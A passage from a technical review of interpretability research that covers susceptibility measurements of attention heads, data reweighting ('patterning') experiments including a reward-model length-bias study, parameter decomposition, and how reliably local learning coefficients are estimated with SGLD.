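| PC3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | closing brackets at one extreme | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 and two others against the rest |

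The five heads that PC2 separates from the others are exactly the previous-token, current-token and induction heads that earlier tests had identified, although PCA did not use those labels. Baker and colleagues found the same correspondence in all four training runs they examined, even though the positions of the circuit's heads differed between runs. The match for PC3 is looser. The heads it picks out include three that ablation had linked to brackets, but also 1:4, whose role is unclear.

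PC1 is harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues suggest it shows that the model has learned to divide its stream of tokens into words. But the similarity between heads may come partly from their estimator, which uses one set of draws in which only the head's weights vary and another in which the whole network's weights vary. Every head's estimate includes the average of ΔL over the whole-network draws, so the estimates tend to rise and fall together.

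Ablation confirmed the grouping of heads, but it doesn't confirm the susceptibility values for individual tokens. For two heads and two datasets, Baker and colleagues plotted each token's susceptibility against the change in its loss when they set the head's output to zero, and found a negligible correlation. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities give information that ablation doesn't.

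In a sample of legal text, head 1:4 has clearly positive susceptibilities on induction patterns. If the head were suppressing those tokens, removing it should make them easier to predict, but Baker and colleagues saw no induction pattern in the ablation results for the same text. They also found no simple relation in a preliminary comparison with neurons that directly raise or lower the probability of particular tokens. Both results would make sense if many positive values reflect the effects of other heads. They could also arise because ablation removes a head entirely, while the sampler changes its weights only slightly.

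The values depend on both the token and how the model uses it. For head 0:0, the values for "to" in scientific papers form two separate groups, positive for the ordinary word and negative inside mathematical notation. For head 1:7, a slash has a positive value in web addresses and a negative one in phrases like "either/or".

PC2 locates the induction circuit as a pattern of loadings over every head in a layer. It shows only that some heads respond together to repeated sequences. Researchers still need attention patterns and path patching to show that information passes from head 0:1 to head 1:6 and to identify which head does the copying.

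### Watching the responses form

In *Embryology of a Language Model* (August 2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues followed the same model through training. They combined the two layers, so each token had a list of sixteen susceptibilities, one per head. They then used UMAP to draw each list as a point on a plane. UMAP is designed to place similar lists near each other, and biologists use it in the same way to follow cells by which genes are active.

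At the end of training, the points formed a long, thin shape, which the researchers called a rainbow serpent after colouring the tokens by type. The length mostly reflected PC1, which accounted for 98.8 percent of the variance at step 900 and 95.2 percent at the end. Induction patterns lay along one side and word endings along the other.

That separation appeared while the induction circuit was forming. Susceptibilities for induction patterns stayed close to zero until about step 2,000, then rose slowly, and began to rise quickly sometime before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the share of variance that PC2 explained among induction tokens grew from 2.3 to 6.4 percent, and the serpent became visibly thicker.

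Earlier measurements gave similar dates. Most of the change in the induction heads' attention and in the model's use of earlier text happened during LM4, which began at step 8,500. The composition scores between previous-token heads and induction heads began rising around step 2,000 and changed slope near step 8,500. Susceptibilities therefore reproduced the circuit's known history, including its slow start, but didn't date the circuit any earlier than the composition scores had.

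Combining the layers also made the circuit less distinct. The PC2 loadings were broadly positive in layer 0 and negative in layer 1, so sorting all sixteen heads by sign would mostly have separated the two layers. The previous-token and current-token heads had the largest loadings in layer 0, and the induction heads had the least negative loadings in layer 1. The clean division in *Structural Inference* depended on analysing each layer separately.

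The plots also showed a new structure, which the researchers named the spacing fin. It consisted of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens that followed other spacing tokens. These tokens broke away from the main body by about step 9,000 and later rejoined it as a protrusion. Tokens farther out along the fin had more spacing tokens before them, in some cases hundreds. The model had apparently learned to distinguish these tokens by how many spacing tokens preceded them.

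Wang, Baker and colleagues could not say how the model does this or which heads are responsible, but they suggest that the computation may be spread across many heads. The fin therefore shows when a structure developed and which text it concerns, but not where it is in the network.

UMAP doesn't reliably preserve distances between groups that are far apart, and it tends to spread points evenly even when the original data are denser in some places, so the length of the serpent or the size of a gap is weak evidence by itself. The researchers relied on large features and checked them against average susceptibilities. They also raised the number of neighbours that UMAP considers from 45 to 125, and the detached group of spacing tokens stayed separate. They found a similar overall shape in all four training runs, but warn that the fin is probably prominent partly because the tokenizer produces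 many separate space tokens.

### Hundreds of patterns in a larger model

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, 780,000 in total, and estimated every attention head's response to each token. They searched for groups in the original lists of susceptibilities and used UMAP only for illustration.

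To do so, they first removed each token's average response across heads, which would otherwise have dominated the distances. They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and looked for sets of tokens with many links inside and few leading out. Conductance, the proportion of a set's links that leave it, is near 0 for a tight cluster and near 1 for a random set. They started from a random token, collected the tokens most closely connected to it, and removed each set before looking for the next.

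It found 510 clusters. Many of them separate different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and one for italics, or an opening bracket in "f(x)" and one in a multiple-choice list. Others group different tokens that have the same use. For example, one cluster contains the letters h, u, y, o and w when they follow a multiplication sign, and another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would".

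Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters in terms of patterns in the next-token probabilities, which they call modes. A technique related to PCA can split the probabilities into these modes. A token's susceptibility is a sum of the model's responses to the modes, weighted by how strongly each mode accounts for the token. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so the heads should respond to them similarly. Nobody can compute all the modes of real text, so the claim that a given cluster reflects a particular mode remains a hypothesis.

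Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a theme that described more than 90 percent of their tokens. The researchers also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, and 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8 percent) matched a feature that was unusually active on the cluster's tokens. The features came from Pythia-70M because none were available for Pythia-14M, so the matches don't show that the two methods found the same mechanism in one network.

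Gordon and colleagues also measured the conductance of the original clusters using susceptibilities from larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It was well below 1 in every model, so the groupings are unlikely to be accidents of one small network. But when the researchers ran the whole search on the larger models, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, so the low count probably reflects a weakness in the method. The researchers suggest harder sampling, noisier distances in high dimensions and overlapping responses as possible causes.

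All three checks concern groups of tokens. The network's heads respond in a characteristic way to the tokens in a cluster, but that response can involve every head. The study is therefore better evidence that susceptibilities identify patterns in text than that they locate the parts of a network that handle those patterns.

### Changing the data and training again

If the link between PC2 and the induction circuit is causal, changing how much the tokens at one end of PC2 count toward the training loss should change how the circuit forms. Wang and Murfet tested this by retraining the small language model with the loss on tokens with large negative PC2 scores, most notably induction patterns, multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models with each setting.

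With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4, they formed sooner and attended more strongly to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. Models with the ordinary weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. Wang and Murfet measured the heads by their attention, so this is an independent test of the prediction.

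This result is stronger evidence for the connection between these tokens and the circuit than for the loadings on particular heads. Wang and Murfet chose which tokens to reweight, not which heads should change, and the number of induction heads varied. A simpler rule that selected repeated pairs of tokens might also have worked, since induction heads are useful only when text repeats.

They call this procedure patterning. It starts from a desired change in a set of observables and uses the susceptibilities to calculate the smallest change in the data that should produce it. In another experiment, small transformers had to recognise correctly nested brackets. The training data also allowed a simpler rule, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet added examples that should raise the LLC of the nesting solution and so make it less likely. The LLC rose as predicted,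 and all 100 retrained models learned the simpler rule.

In the reverse intervention, Wang and Murfet added examples meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, the LLC fell for both solutions, but it fell further for nesting, so more models still learned nesting, as intended. Average accuracy on the sequences that distinguish the two rules rose from 0.310 to 0.497. They suggest that their changes were too large for a formula that describes infinitesimal ones. Both observables covered the whole network, so the experiment doesn't test whether susceptibilities can locate a structure.

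### A reward model with nine billion parameters

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the procedure to a much larger network, a reward model. Reward models score possible responses to a prompt, and developers use those scores to train language models. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. That response is often the longer one, so reward models tend to favour length and formatting even when these don't improve the response.

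The researchers trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a public language model, on 74,508 pairs. They measured its bias with RM-Bench, a test that pairs correct and incorrect responses. The correct response is longer or more elaborately formatted in the Easy split, while the incorrect response is longer or more elaborately formatted in the Hard split. Both responses have the same style in the Normal split. The model scored 87.6 percent on Easy and 42.4 percent on Hard.

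The observables were the model's losses on these three splits, with no component singled out. The researchers estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change each loss. They then calculated weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, and retrained the model. About 5 percent of pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs.

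Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points to 56.6 percent, averaged over five runs. Accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0 points. The new model relied less on style, but its overall score hardly changed. Its accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points.

The procedure also had a serious side effect, lowering Easy accuracy by 44.1 points on safety prompts that deserve an answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet found 2,112 training pairs that could explain this, in which a short refusal was rejected in favor of an answer at least twice as long. The procedure had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27. When the researchers reset these pairs' weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard remained.

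The weights also raised Hard accuracy in other models without new measurements. The gain was 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

The changes were far too large for the theory to guarantee the result. The predicted shifts were about as large as the losses, so the researchers used the susceptibilities to choose the intervention's direction and found its strength by trial and error. They used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings.

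The study traces a behaviour to particular training examples, but not to any part of the network. Locating it in heads would take much more computation, because each component needs its own set of posterior draws, whereas losses on several benchmarks can share one set. Estimating the susceptibilities for this model already took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. Baker and colleagues report spending about $2,000 to measure all 384 heads of Pythia-410M at a single checkpoint, and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. Following those heads through training would multiply the cost by the number of checkpoints.

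George Wang and Murfet coauthored all five of these language-model and reward-model studies, so the repeated training runs and the tests on other models are not independent replications. An outside group could usefully test the method by predicting from susceptibilities alone which heads perform an unfamiliar task, then checking the prediction with ablation and path patching.

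## 2024 to 2026: whether attention heads are the right parts to measure

Researchers have mostly measured attention heads because a transformer's design already divides its attention weights into heads. Training doesn't force mechanisms to follow that division. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to lower a single loss, and a resulting mechanism may occupy one head, part of a head, or several heads.

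### Coefficients that depend on the grouping

A component's LLC may change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, even though the whole network's LLC does not. Wang and colleagues define a component's LLC relative to a chosen split of the weights into a component V and a remainder U, and a different split of the same network can give different values. The calculations below apply their definition to toy losses and are not published results.

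In the earlier example, the loss is (u + v)² and both trained weights are 0. If the parts are u and v, each has a coefficient of ½. The sum u + v and the difference u − v also describe the same network. The loss is then the square of the sum, so the sum has a coefficient of ½ and the difference has a coefficient of 0.

| Parts | First part | Second part | Sum of the parts | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
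| u and v | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| u + v and u − v | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| u and u + v | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

In the first row, v stays fixed and u has a coefficient of ½. In the last row, u + v stays fixed, so v moves in the opposite direction to u, the loss stays at zero, and u has a coefficient of 0. The coefficient of a single weight, or of a head, is therefore defined only relative to what is held fixed while it moves.

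Rewriting the weights inside V doesn't change the component's exact coefficient, as long as V and everything outside it stay separate, because the same settings of the network are still available to the component.

### Symmetries inside a head

Measurements of whole heads avoid a redundancy that affects measurements of single matrices. A head's attention score between two positions depends on the product of its query and key matrices. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix, and the key matrix by the matching inverse, leaves the product and the head's behaviour unchanged. Similarly, the value and output matrices affect the network only through their product (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*).

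In a simplified case, the query and key matrices are single numbers a and b whose product should be 1, and training ends at a = b = 1. The loss, (ab − 1)², is zero along the whole curve ab = 1, so the pair has a coefficient of ½. With b held at 1, the loss is (a − 1)², so the coefficient for a alone is also ½, and the same is true for b with a held at 1. The separate coefficients add up to 1, twice the coefficient for the pair, because both include the same constraint on the product.

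In a head that reads from 768 dimensions and works in 128, the value and output matrices have 98,304 weights each, and they can change together in 128² = 16,384 independent ways without changing their product. If the data completely determined the product, measuring the coefficient of each matrix separately would give a total of 98,304, while measuring them jointly would give 90,112. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, which removes most of this freedom from the query and key matrices but doesn't affect the value and output matrices.

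Rescaling the weights can change the estimates even when it leaves the outputs and exact coefficients unchanged, because the pull towards the trained weights depends on distance in the raw weights. For example, going from a = b = 1 to a = 2 and b = ½ leaves every output unchanged and the pair's exact coefficient at ½. But with Wang and colleagues' settings and the loss treated as quadratic near each point, Ji and colleagues' formula gives estimates of 0.188 at the first point and 0.280 at the second. A head's curve could therefore drift if training shifted scale from one of its matrices to another, even if the head still computed the same function.

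### Heads with several jobs, and jobs with several heads

Measuring whole heads doesn't help if learned mechanisms don't correspond to individual heads. In the two-layer model of Wang and colleagues, head 1:3 completes pairs such as "neither ... nor", but also abbreviations such as "N.A.S.A.", superlatives and questions. It is labelled a Dyck head, but about a third of its most affected positions fitted skip n-grams. Head 1:4 handles date ranges and stock phrases from news articles, along with verbs such as "prevent ... from". Each head has only one curve for all of its behaviors.

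A job can also be spread across several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a four-layer model with six heads per layer. Head 1 of layer 1 (counting from zero) looked like an ordinary previous-token head, with about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token. The researchers split the layer's matrices into simpler pieces, by a method explained below, and traced this behaviour to one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix, both of which extend across the layer's heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query pieces had no distinguishable effect.

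The heads involved read from largely different parts of the residual stream. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the heads carry different information forward rather than only duplicating each other. The same query piece also works with a second key piece to direct attention to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, again in most of the heads, including head 1. A coefficient for head 1 would therefore measure its share of at least two functions, with the other heads' shares held fixed.

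Some mechanisms in that layer are less spread out. A query piece for verbs like "is" after "it" or "there" has most of its weight in head 3, some in head 5 and almost none elsewhere. Heads may therefore be reasonable units for some mechanisms in a layer but poor ones for others. The susceptibility patterns that Baker and colleagues found across many heads are compatible with this.

### Weights that have no clear job

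Some connections in a network may have no function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers calculated its virtual weights, the direct effects of one unit on another, by multiplying the matrices between them. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so the direct path from input tokens to output tokens alone has nearly 17 million virtual weights. These all pass through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so training cannot set them independently, and some take values that do not help any prediction. The researchers call these interference weights.

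For example, to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths outweigh it, so it does little harm.

To find such weights, the researchers estimated how much each virtual weight changes the model's output and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a large weight was not necessarily important. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. Even so, the helpful virtual weights outnumbered the parameters in the original model.

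The study doesn't estimate learning coefficients, but it suggests a difficulty in interpreting them. Each actual weight in a head contributes to many virtual weights, so changing it alters useful and accidental connections together, and the loss reflects only their combined effect. A head's coefficient could be high partly because many changes to its weights would strengthen harmful connections, in which case it would be weak evidence of what the head has learned.

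### Using degeneracy to find the parts

If heads are unreliable units, researchers might find better ones using the loss landscape, as Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that degenerate directions obscure a network's structure, and that rewriting the network in coordinates without them should make it easier to interpret.

Suppose two activations in a layer are always equal on the data. A later unit that reads them with weights u and v depends only on u + v, so the loss has the form (u + v)². In the coordinates u + v and u − v, the data constrain the first and leave the second free. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues generalised this to any linear dependence between a layer's activations. They found two further sources of degeneracy: linear dependence between the gradients passed back to a layer, and ReLUs that switch on for the same inputs. They introduced coordinates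 called the Interaction Basis, which remove the freedom due to dependent activations and gradients. They also gave a heuristic argument that networks made of separate modules are more degenerate, and built a metric to search for such modules.

They had to change the LLC for this purpose. They replaced the training loss with the squared difference from the network's own outputs, which puts every checkpoint at a minimum, much as Ji and colleagues later did with the KL divergence. They also stopped taking the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, because a trained network contains noise that doesn't need explaining. Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c = 0.1, the coefficient is close to ¼ for tolerances well above 0.0002 and close to ½ for tolerances well below it. How to choose the tolerance remains an open problem. They suggest fitting it to the question, for instance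 by basing it on how much training runs with different random starting points vary.

### Parameter decomposition

From 2025, an overlapping group of researchers tried to learn the parts directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that writes a network's full list of weights as a sum of vectors, each meant to be one mechanism. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements. The vectors must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any given input, and each should involve as few matrices and independent directions as possible.

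The parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* is closely related to the data-refined LLC. If an input doesn't need one of the decomposition's vectors, removing that vector leaves the output for that input unchanged, so the vector is a degenerate direction for that input. Wang and colleagues choose a dataset and then measure degeneracy on it, whereas the decomposition method searches for the inputs and directions together. An exact LLC depends only on the immediate neighbourhood of the trained weights, while a decomposition requires the output to hold steady as the vector is reduced from full size to zero.

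The original method needed vectors as large as the whole network, which made it expensive. The later versions use pieces of a single matrix, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The 2026 version, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of such pieces plus a remainder.
2. Train a second network to assign every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position. The remainder always has an importance of 0.
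3. Multiply each piece by a number m between its g and 1, run the network, and compare its output with the original output using the KL divergence. Do this with random values of m, and again with values chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.
4. Adjust the pieces and their importances to minimise a weighted sum of five terms: the damage under random removals, the damage under the worst removals found, the total importance, an extra penalty on pieces that are important for many tokens, and the size of the remainder.

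Removing any combination of unimportant pieces must therefore leave the network's behavior essentially unchanged. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both has no effect but removing only one does, so the method counts both as important.

The researchers applied this to a 67-million-parameter model they had trained on part of the Pile. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 possible pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, each token position needed 205 of them. When they varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. This is encouraging, because the number of parts found by some rival methods grows with the number allowed.

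The pieces reproduce the network only approximately:

| Version of the network | Loss | Training compute at which the original had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the important pieces, the network predicts text no better than the original did an eighth of the way through training. The decomposition could therefore miss much of what the network learned later, which matters for studies of development. It also fails when the search for damaging removals runs longer. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, compared with 67 when the researchers removed every matrix entirely. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they accept that the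 decomposition is not at all robust to the longer search.

The number of parts a behaviour seems to need also depends on the test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. If the researchers keep only six pieces and switch off the rest, this rises to 0.895. But if they let the other pieces vary in the most damaging way, it falls below 0.0005. A search that included such variations kept 150 pieces, and even these gave only 0.443. Localisation in general may therefore find a small set of parts that can produce a behaviour but miss most of the parts that are normally involved in it.

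The learned pieces, like heads, can combine unrelated jobs. The researchers saw signs that some pieces did one job when the incoming signal was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative. One piece in the path from "princess" to "her" responds to both female names and scientific text.

### Larger models and other objectives

Whether the Goodfire method works on larger networks is uncertain. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) used it and their own method to decompose one matrix from each of three public models. To compare the resulting pieces, they gave a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. For the matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the language model was right 20 percent of the time with pieces from the Goodfire method, the same as guessing, and 62 percent of the time with pieces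 from theirs. They ran the comparison themselves, and someone with more experience of the Goodfire method might have obtained better pieces from it.

Cao and colleagues tie each piece to a feature in the network's activations and train the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. They argue that this extra information is necessary because a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone don't show which one the network uses. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes another method, which reconstructs gradients for individual examples instead of the weights. The learned parts therefore depend on the objective used to train them, just as component coefficients depend on the grouping.

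In GPT-2 Small, Cao and colleagues found pieces for the steps of indirect object identification, the task with Ann and Ben. These pieces belonged to heads that earlier research had linked to the same steps. For this circuit, at least, the learned parts are finer than heads but consistent with the division into heads.

### Choosing parts for a study of training

No published study appears to have applied parameter decomposition to a series of checkpoints. Fitting each checkpoint separately would lead to the same matching problem as with sparse autoencoders, because a piece at one checkpoint may not correspond to any piece at the next. Pieces fitted only at the end of training would add up to the final weights but not the earlier ones, and would tend to miss mechanisms that formed and later disappeared.

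Heads avoid this problem because they occupy the same positions in the weight matrices throughout training. The architecture also defines them in advance, so researchers don't have to search for them and can't keep adjusting the grouping until the curves look meaningful. A decomposition requires a separate training process with its own settings, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues say they are not confident that their choice of loss terms is optimal. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the work of decomposition by recovering only the mechanisms that process a particular set of data, which someone must choose.

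These advantages currently seem decisive for dating changes. A fixed head's curve is clearly defined at every checkpoint, even if the head's job changes. The case for learned parts is stronger for locating a mechanism. Anyone who called head 1 of layer 1 "the previous-token head" would have missed most of the layer's previous-token behaviour, and a more precise coefficient for that head would not have revealed it.

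The two approaches could be combined, because the weight-refined LLC is defined for any choice of directions to vary and to hold fixed. V could be the directions of a few learned pieces instead of those of a head. Researchers could then check whether a rise in one head's coefficient also appears when they measure a mechanism that spans several heads. They would still have to decide what to freeze, and the example with u and u + v shows that this decision alone can change the coefficient from ½ to 0.

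## 2025 and 2026: estimating component coefficients in larger models

Researchers estimate a component's coefficient by averaging the rise in loss over a few hundred or a few thousand noisy steps and multiplying by nβ. The exact coefficient depends only on the network, the data and the choice of component, but the estimate also depends on β, γ, the step size, the length of the run and the scale of the weights.

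Wang and colleagues claimed in 2024 only that the ordering of their estimates is probably right, because a checkpoint in mid-training is rarely at a minimum and nobody knows a transformer's true coefficient. They supported this claim with accurate estimates in networks with known coefficients, and with earlier studies in which LLC curves had been a useful signal of development. Comparisons between heads depend on the ordering, so it deserves closer testing than the values.

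### A perfect sampler on a quadratic loss

If the loss is exactly quadratic and the sampler is perfect, the draws along a direction with curvature μ have a variance of 1/(nβμ + γ). The formula of Ji and colleagues given earlier follows from this, and writing a for nβ/γ makes it more compact:

contribution of one direction = ½ · aμ/(1 + aμ)

The estimate for a component is the sum of the contributions from each of its directions. In 1992, David MacKay used twice this sum as the effective number of well-determined parameters in a network.

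In the formula, a direction adds about ½ whatever its curvature when aμ is much larger than 1, so the estimate is half the number of constrained directions, which is also the exact coefficient for a quadratic loss. When aμ is much smaller than 1, a direction adds about ½aμ, so the estimate is a constant times the sum of the curvatures and contains the same information as the trace of the Hessian. The two regimes meet at μ = 1/a, where a direction adds ¼.

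This meeting point varies widely across published settings. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used the same nβ as Wang and colleagues but a far weaker pull. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) used a weak pull and a much larger nβ to test samplers on deep linear networks. The last two columns below show what the formula gives for a perfect sampler at these settings, and are not published results.

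| Network | nβ | γ | a | Curvature at which a direction adds ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of the two-layer language model (2024) | 30 | 200 | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| Regression transformers (2025) | 30 | 0.01 | 3,000 | 0.0003 |
| Deep linear networks (2025) | 72,000 | 1 | 72,000 | 0.00001 |
| Heads of Pythia-1B, main SGLD sweep (2026) | 1.77 | 0.012 | 148 | 0.007 |

Curvatures in different networks are not directly comparable, but the gaps in the last column are too wide to ignore.

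At the 2024 settings, shallow directions add so little to the estimate that two heads can be ranked in the wrong order. For example, a head with 10 constrained directions of curvature 100 can get a higher estimate than a head with 100 constrained directions of curvature 0.1, even though the second head has the larger coefficient.

| | Exact coefficient | Estimate at a = 0.15 | Estimate at a = 3,000 |
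|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 5 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Head B | 50 | 0.7 | 49.8 |

B's exact coefficient is ten times A's, but at the 2024 settings its estimate is about a sixth of A's. Real heads may not differ in this way. Suppose each head's curvatures are sorted from largest to smallest, and each of one head's curvatures is at least as large as the other head's curvature at the same rank. Then estimates from a perfect sampler can't reverse the order of the two heads' exact coefficients. But researchers would have to know the curvatures to check whether this condition holds.

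Increasing *a* doesn't fully solve the problem. Ji and colleagues estimated the curvatures of all 144 components of Pythia-1B and found no gap between constrained and unconstrained directions. With distances measured relative to the typical size of the weights, the formula's estimate grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in *a* between 10,000 and a million. Because the count didn't level off, the number of constrained directions in a head of this network means the number whose curvature exceeds a chosen threshold.

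### What a real chain adds

SGLD takes steps of finite size, and a step that is too large overshoots the minimum. Ji and colleagues derive a formula for runs of finite length on a quadratic loss, which gives the size of this error. In a long run, the finite steps multiply a direction's contribution by 1/(1 − x/2), where x = ε(nβμ + γ)/2 and ε is the step size. The chain diverges when x reaches 2.

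For the 2024 step size of 0.001, that happens at a curvature of about 127. Head A's curvature of 100 is below this limit, but its estimate would still be about 23 instead of 4.7. Wang and colleagues' model has curvatures of up to 5,000, but these are for the whole network, so individual heads may or may not reach the limit. In a real network the loss eventually flattens out, so the chain might not diverge even above the limit. The estimate would then reflect the loss at some distance from the checkpoint.

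Small steps cause the opposite error if the run is too short. Carroll and colleagues ran eight chains of 4,000 steps with a step size of 0.00005, and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. At that step size, a pull of 0.01 cancels only about a thousandth of a displacement over the entire run, so the length of the run limits the movement of unconstrained weights more than γ does. With these settings, the estimate for head B would be about 19 instead of 50.

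Carroll and colleagues chose their settings by trying a range of values and checking plots of the loss during each run. A loss that is still rising suggests that the chain needs more time. In the main sweep of Pythia-1B by Ji and colleagues, the loss was still rising during the last 60 draws in about 90 percent of cases. Averaging only the last 60 draws, instead of the whole run, nearly doubled the typical estimate but hardly changed the ranking of the components, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two versions. This is good evidence that a ranking can be repeatable even when the values are not, though a repeatable ranking can still differ from the true one.

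The estimate has another error while a head is still learning. If the loss has gradient g and no curvature along some direction, the draws drift downhill and the estimate falls by (nβ)²g²/γ. At the 2024 settings this is 4.5g², again assuming a perfect sampler. Because the error grows with the square of the gradient, it is likely to be largest while a head is changing fastest, which is when the curve is of most interest. Researchers could estimate g at each checkpoint and report the error beside the curve.

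The scale of the weights also affects the estimates, because γ penalises distance in the raw weights, as the earlier example of rescaled query and key matrices showed. Ji and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by measuring each displacement relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. When they repeated the measurement with equal displacements in the raw weights, the rank correlation between the components' estimates and their ablation effects rose from 0.64 to 0.86. The ablation effects were the same in both comparisons, so the order of the components by estimate must have changed. The overall size of the displacements also differed, so the switch to raw weights may not be the only cause.

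By contrast, doubling or halving the radius or the temperature left the ranking of 18 components almost unchanged, with correlations of at least 0.975. This is weaker evidence of robustness than the correlations suggest, because the estimates were close to proportional to a, which puts them in the regime where the estimate is a sum of curvatures. In that regime, a modest change in a multiplies every component's estimate by about the same factor, so their order barely changes.

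### Networks with known coefficients

Early tests compared SGLD with slower methods or with theoretical values. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) compared it with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which tests each proposed step and rejects some so that the samples follow the intended distribution. SGLD omits this test and computes the gradient from small batches, so its estimates aren't guaranteed to be unbiased. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two methods gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster. However, the network had fewer than a thousand weights, and agreement between the methods doesn't show that either estimate is correct.

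Lau and colleagues also used MALA's acceptance rate to check their SGLD runs on deep linear networks. They tuned the step size once for each size of network, and the acceptance rate varied widely between networks of similar size. They concluded that the right step size depends on the local shape of the loss as well as the number of weights, and that a low acceptance rate may indicate a poor estimate. The same problem could affect a study that uses one step size for every head at every checkpoint.

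The theoretical values in that test were only lower bounds. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the weight settings that solve the task, and a randomly generated solution may have a higher one. Their own benchmark generates solutions whose coefficients are known exactly. They can test "special" solutions, the most degenerate ones in a network, in networks of up to about 100 million weights. "Generic" solutions are usually less degenerate, but their coefficients take so much work to compute that they could test them only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

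They compared SGLD with four alternatives. RMSProp-SGLD, which adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, was the most useful for large networks. Every method reached an average error near zero at some step size, but RMSProp-SGLD and a similar method based on the Adam optimiser did so over a wider range of step sizes. In the 10-million-weight networks, a significant share of plain SGLD's runs failed with numerical errors at the step sizes where it was accurate on average.

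The errors also depended on how degenerate the solution was. Plain SGLD underestimated the coefficients of special solutions but was accurate for generic ones. RMSProp-SGLD overestimated the coefficients of generic solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. Since special solutions have the lowest coefficients in a network, both errors would tend to exaggerate the difference between the two kinds without reversing it.

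That mildly supports the claim about ordering, as does a direct test. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often the estimates put pairs of networks in the right order. RMSProp-SGLD and the Adam version did well over a wider range of step sizes than the other methods. Their ordering became reliable at smaller steps than their values did, so estimates can rank networks correctly even when their values are inaccurate.

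This evidence applies only loosely to heads. The networks in the 10-million-weight group had between 2 and 20 layers and widths from 500 to 2,000, so many pairs had very different architectures. Two heads in one layer have the same number of weights and may have similar coefficients, which should make them harder to rank. The benchmark also set a to about 72,000, well within the range where the estimate counts directions, while the 2024 study of heads used 0.15. Deep linear networks also don't contain every kind of degeneracy. Their coefficients are always half the number of directions that lead away from the set of solutions, whereas a loss of w⁴ has one such direction but a coefficient of ¼, not ½.

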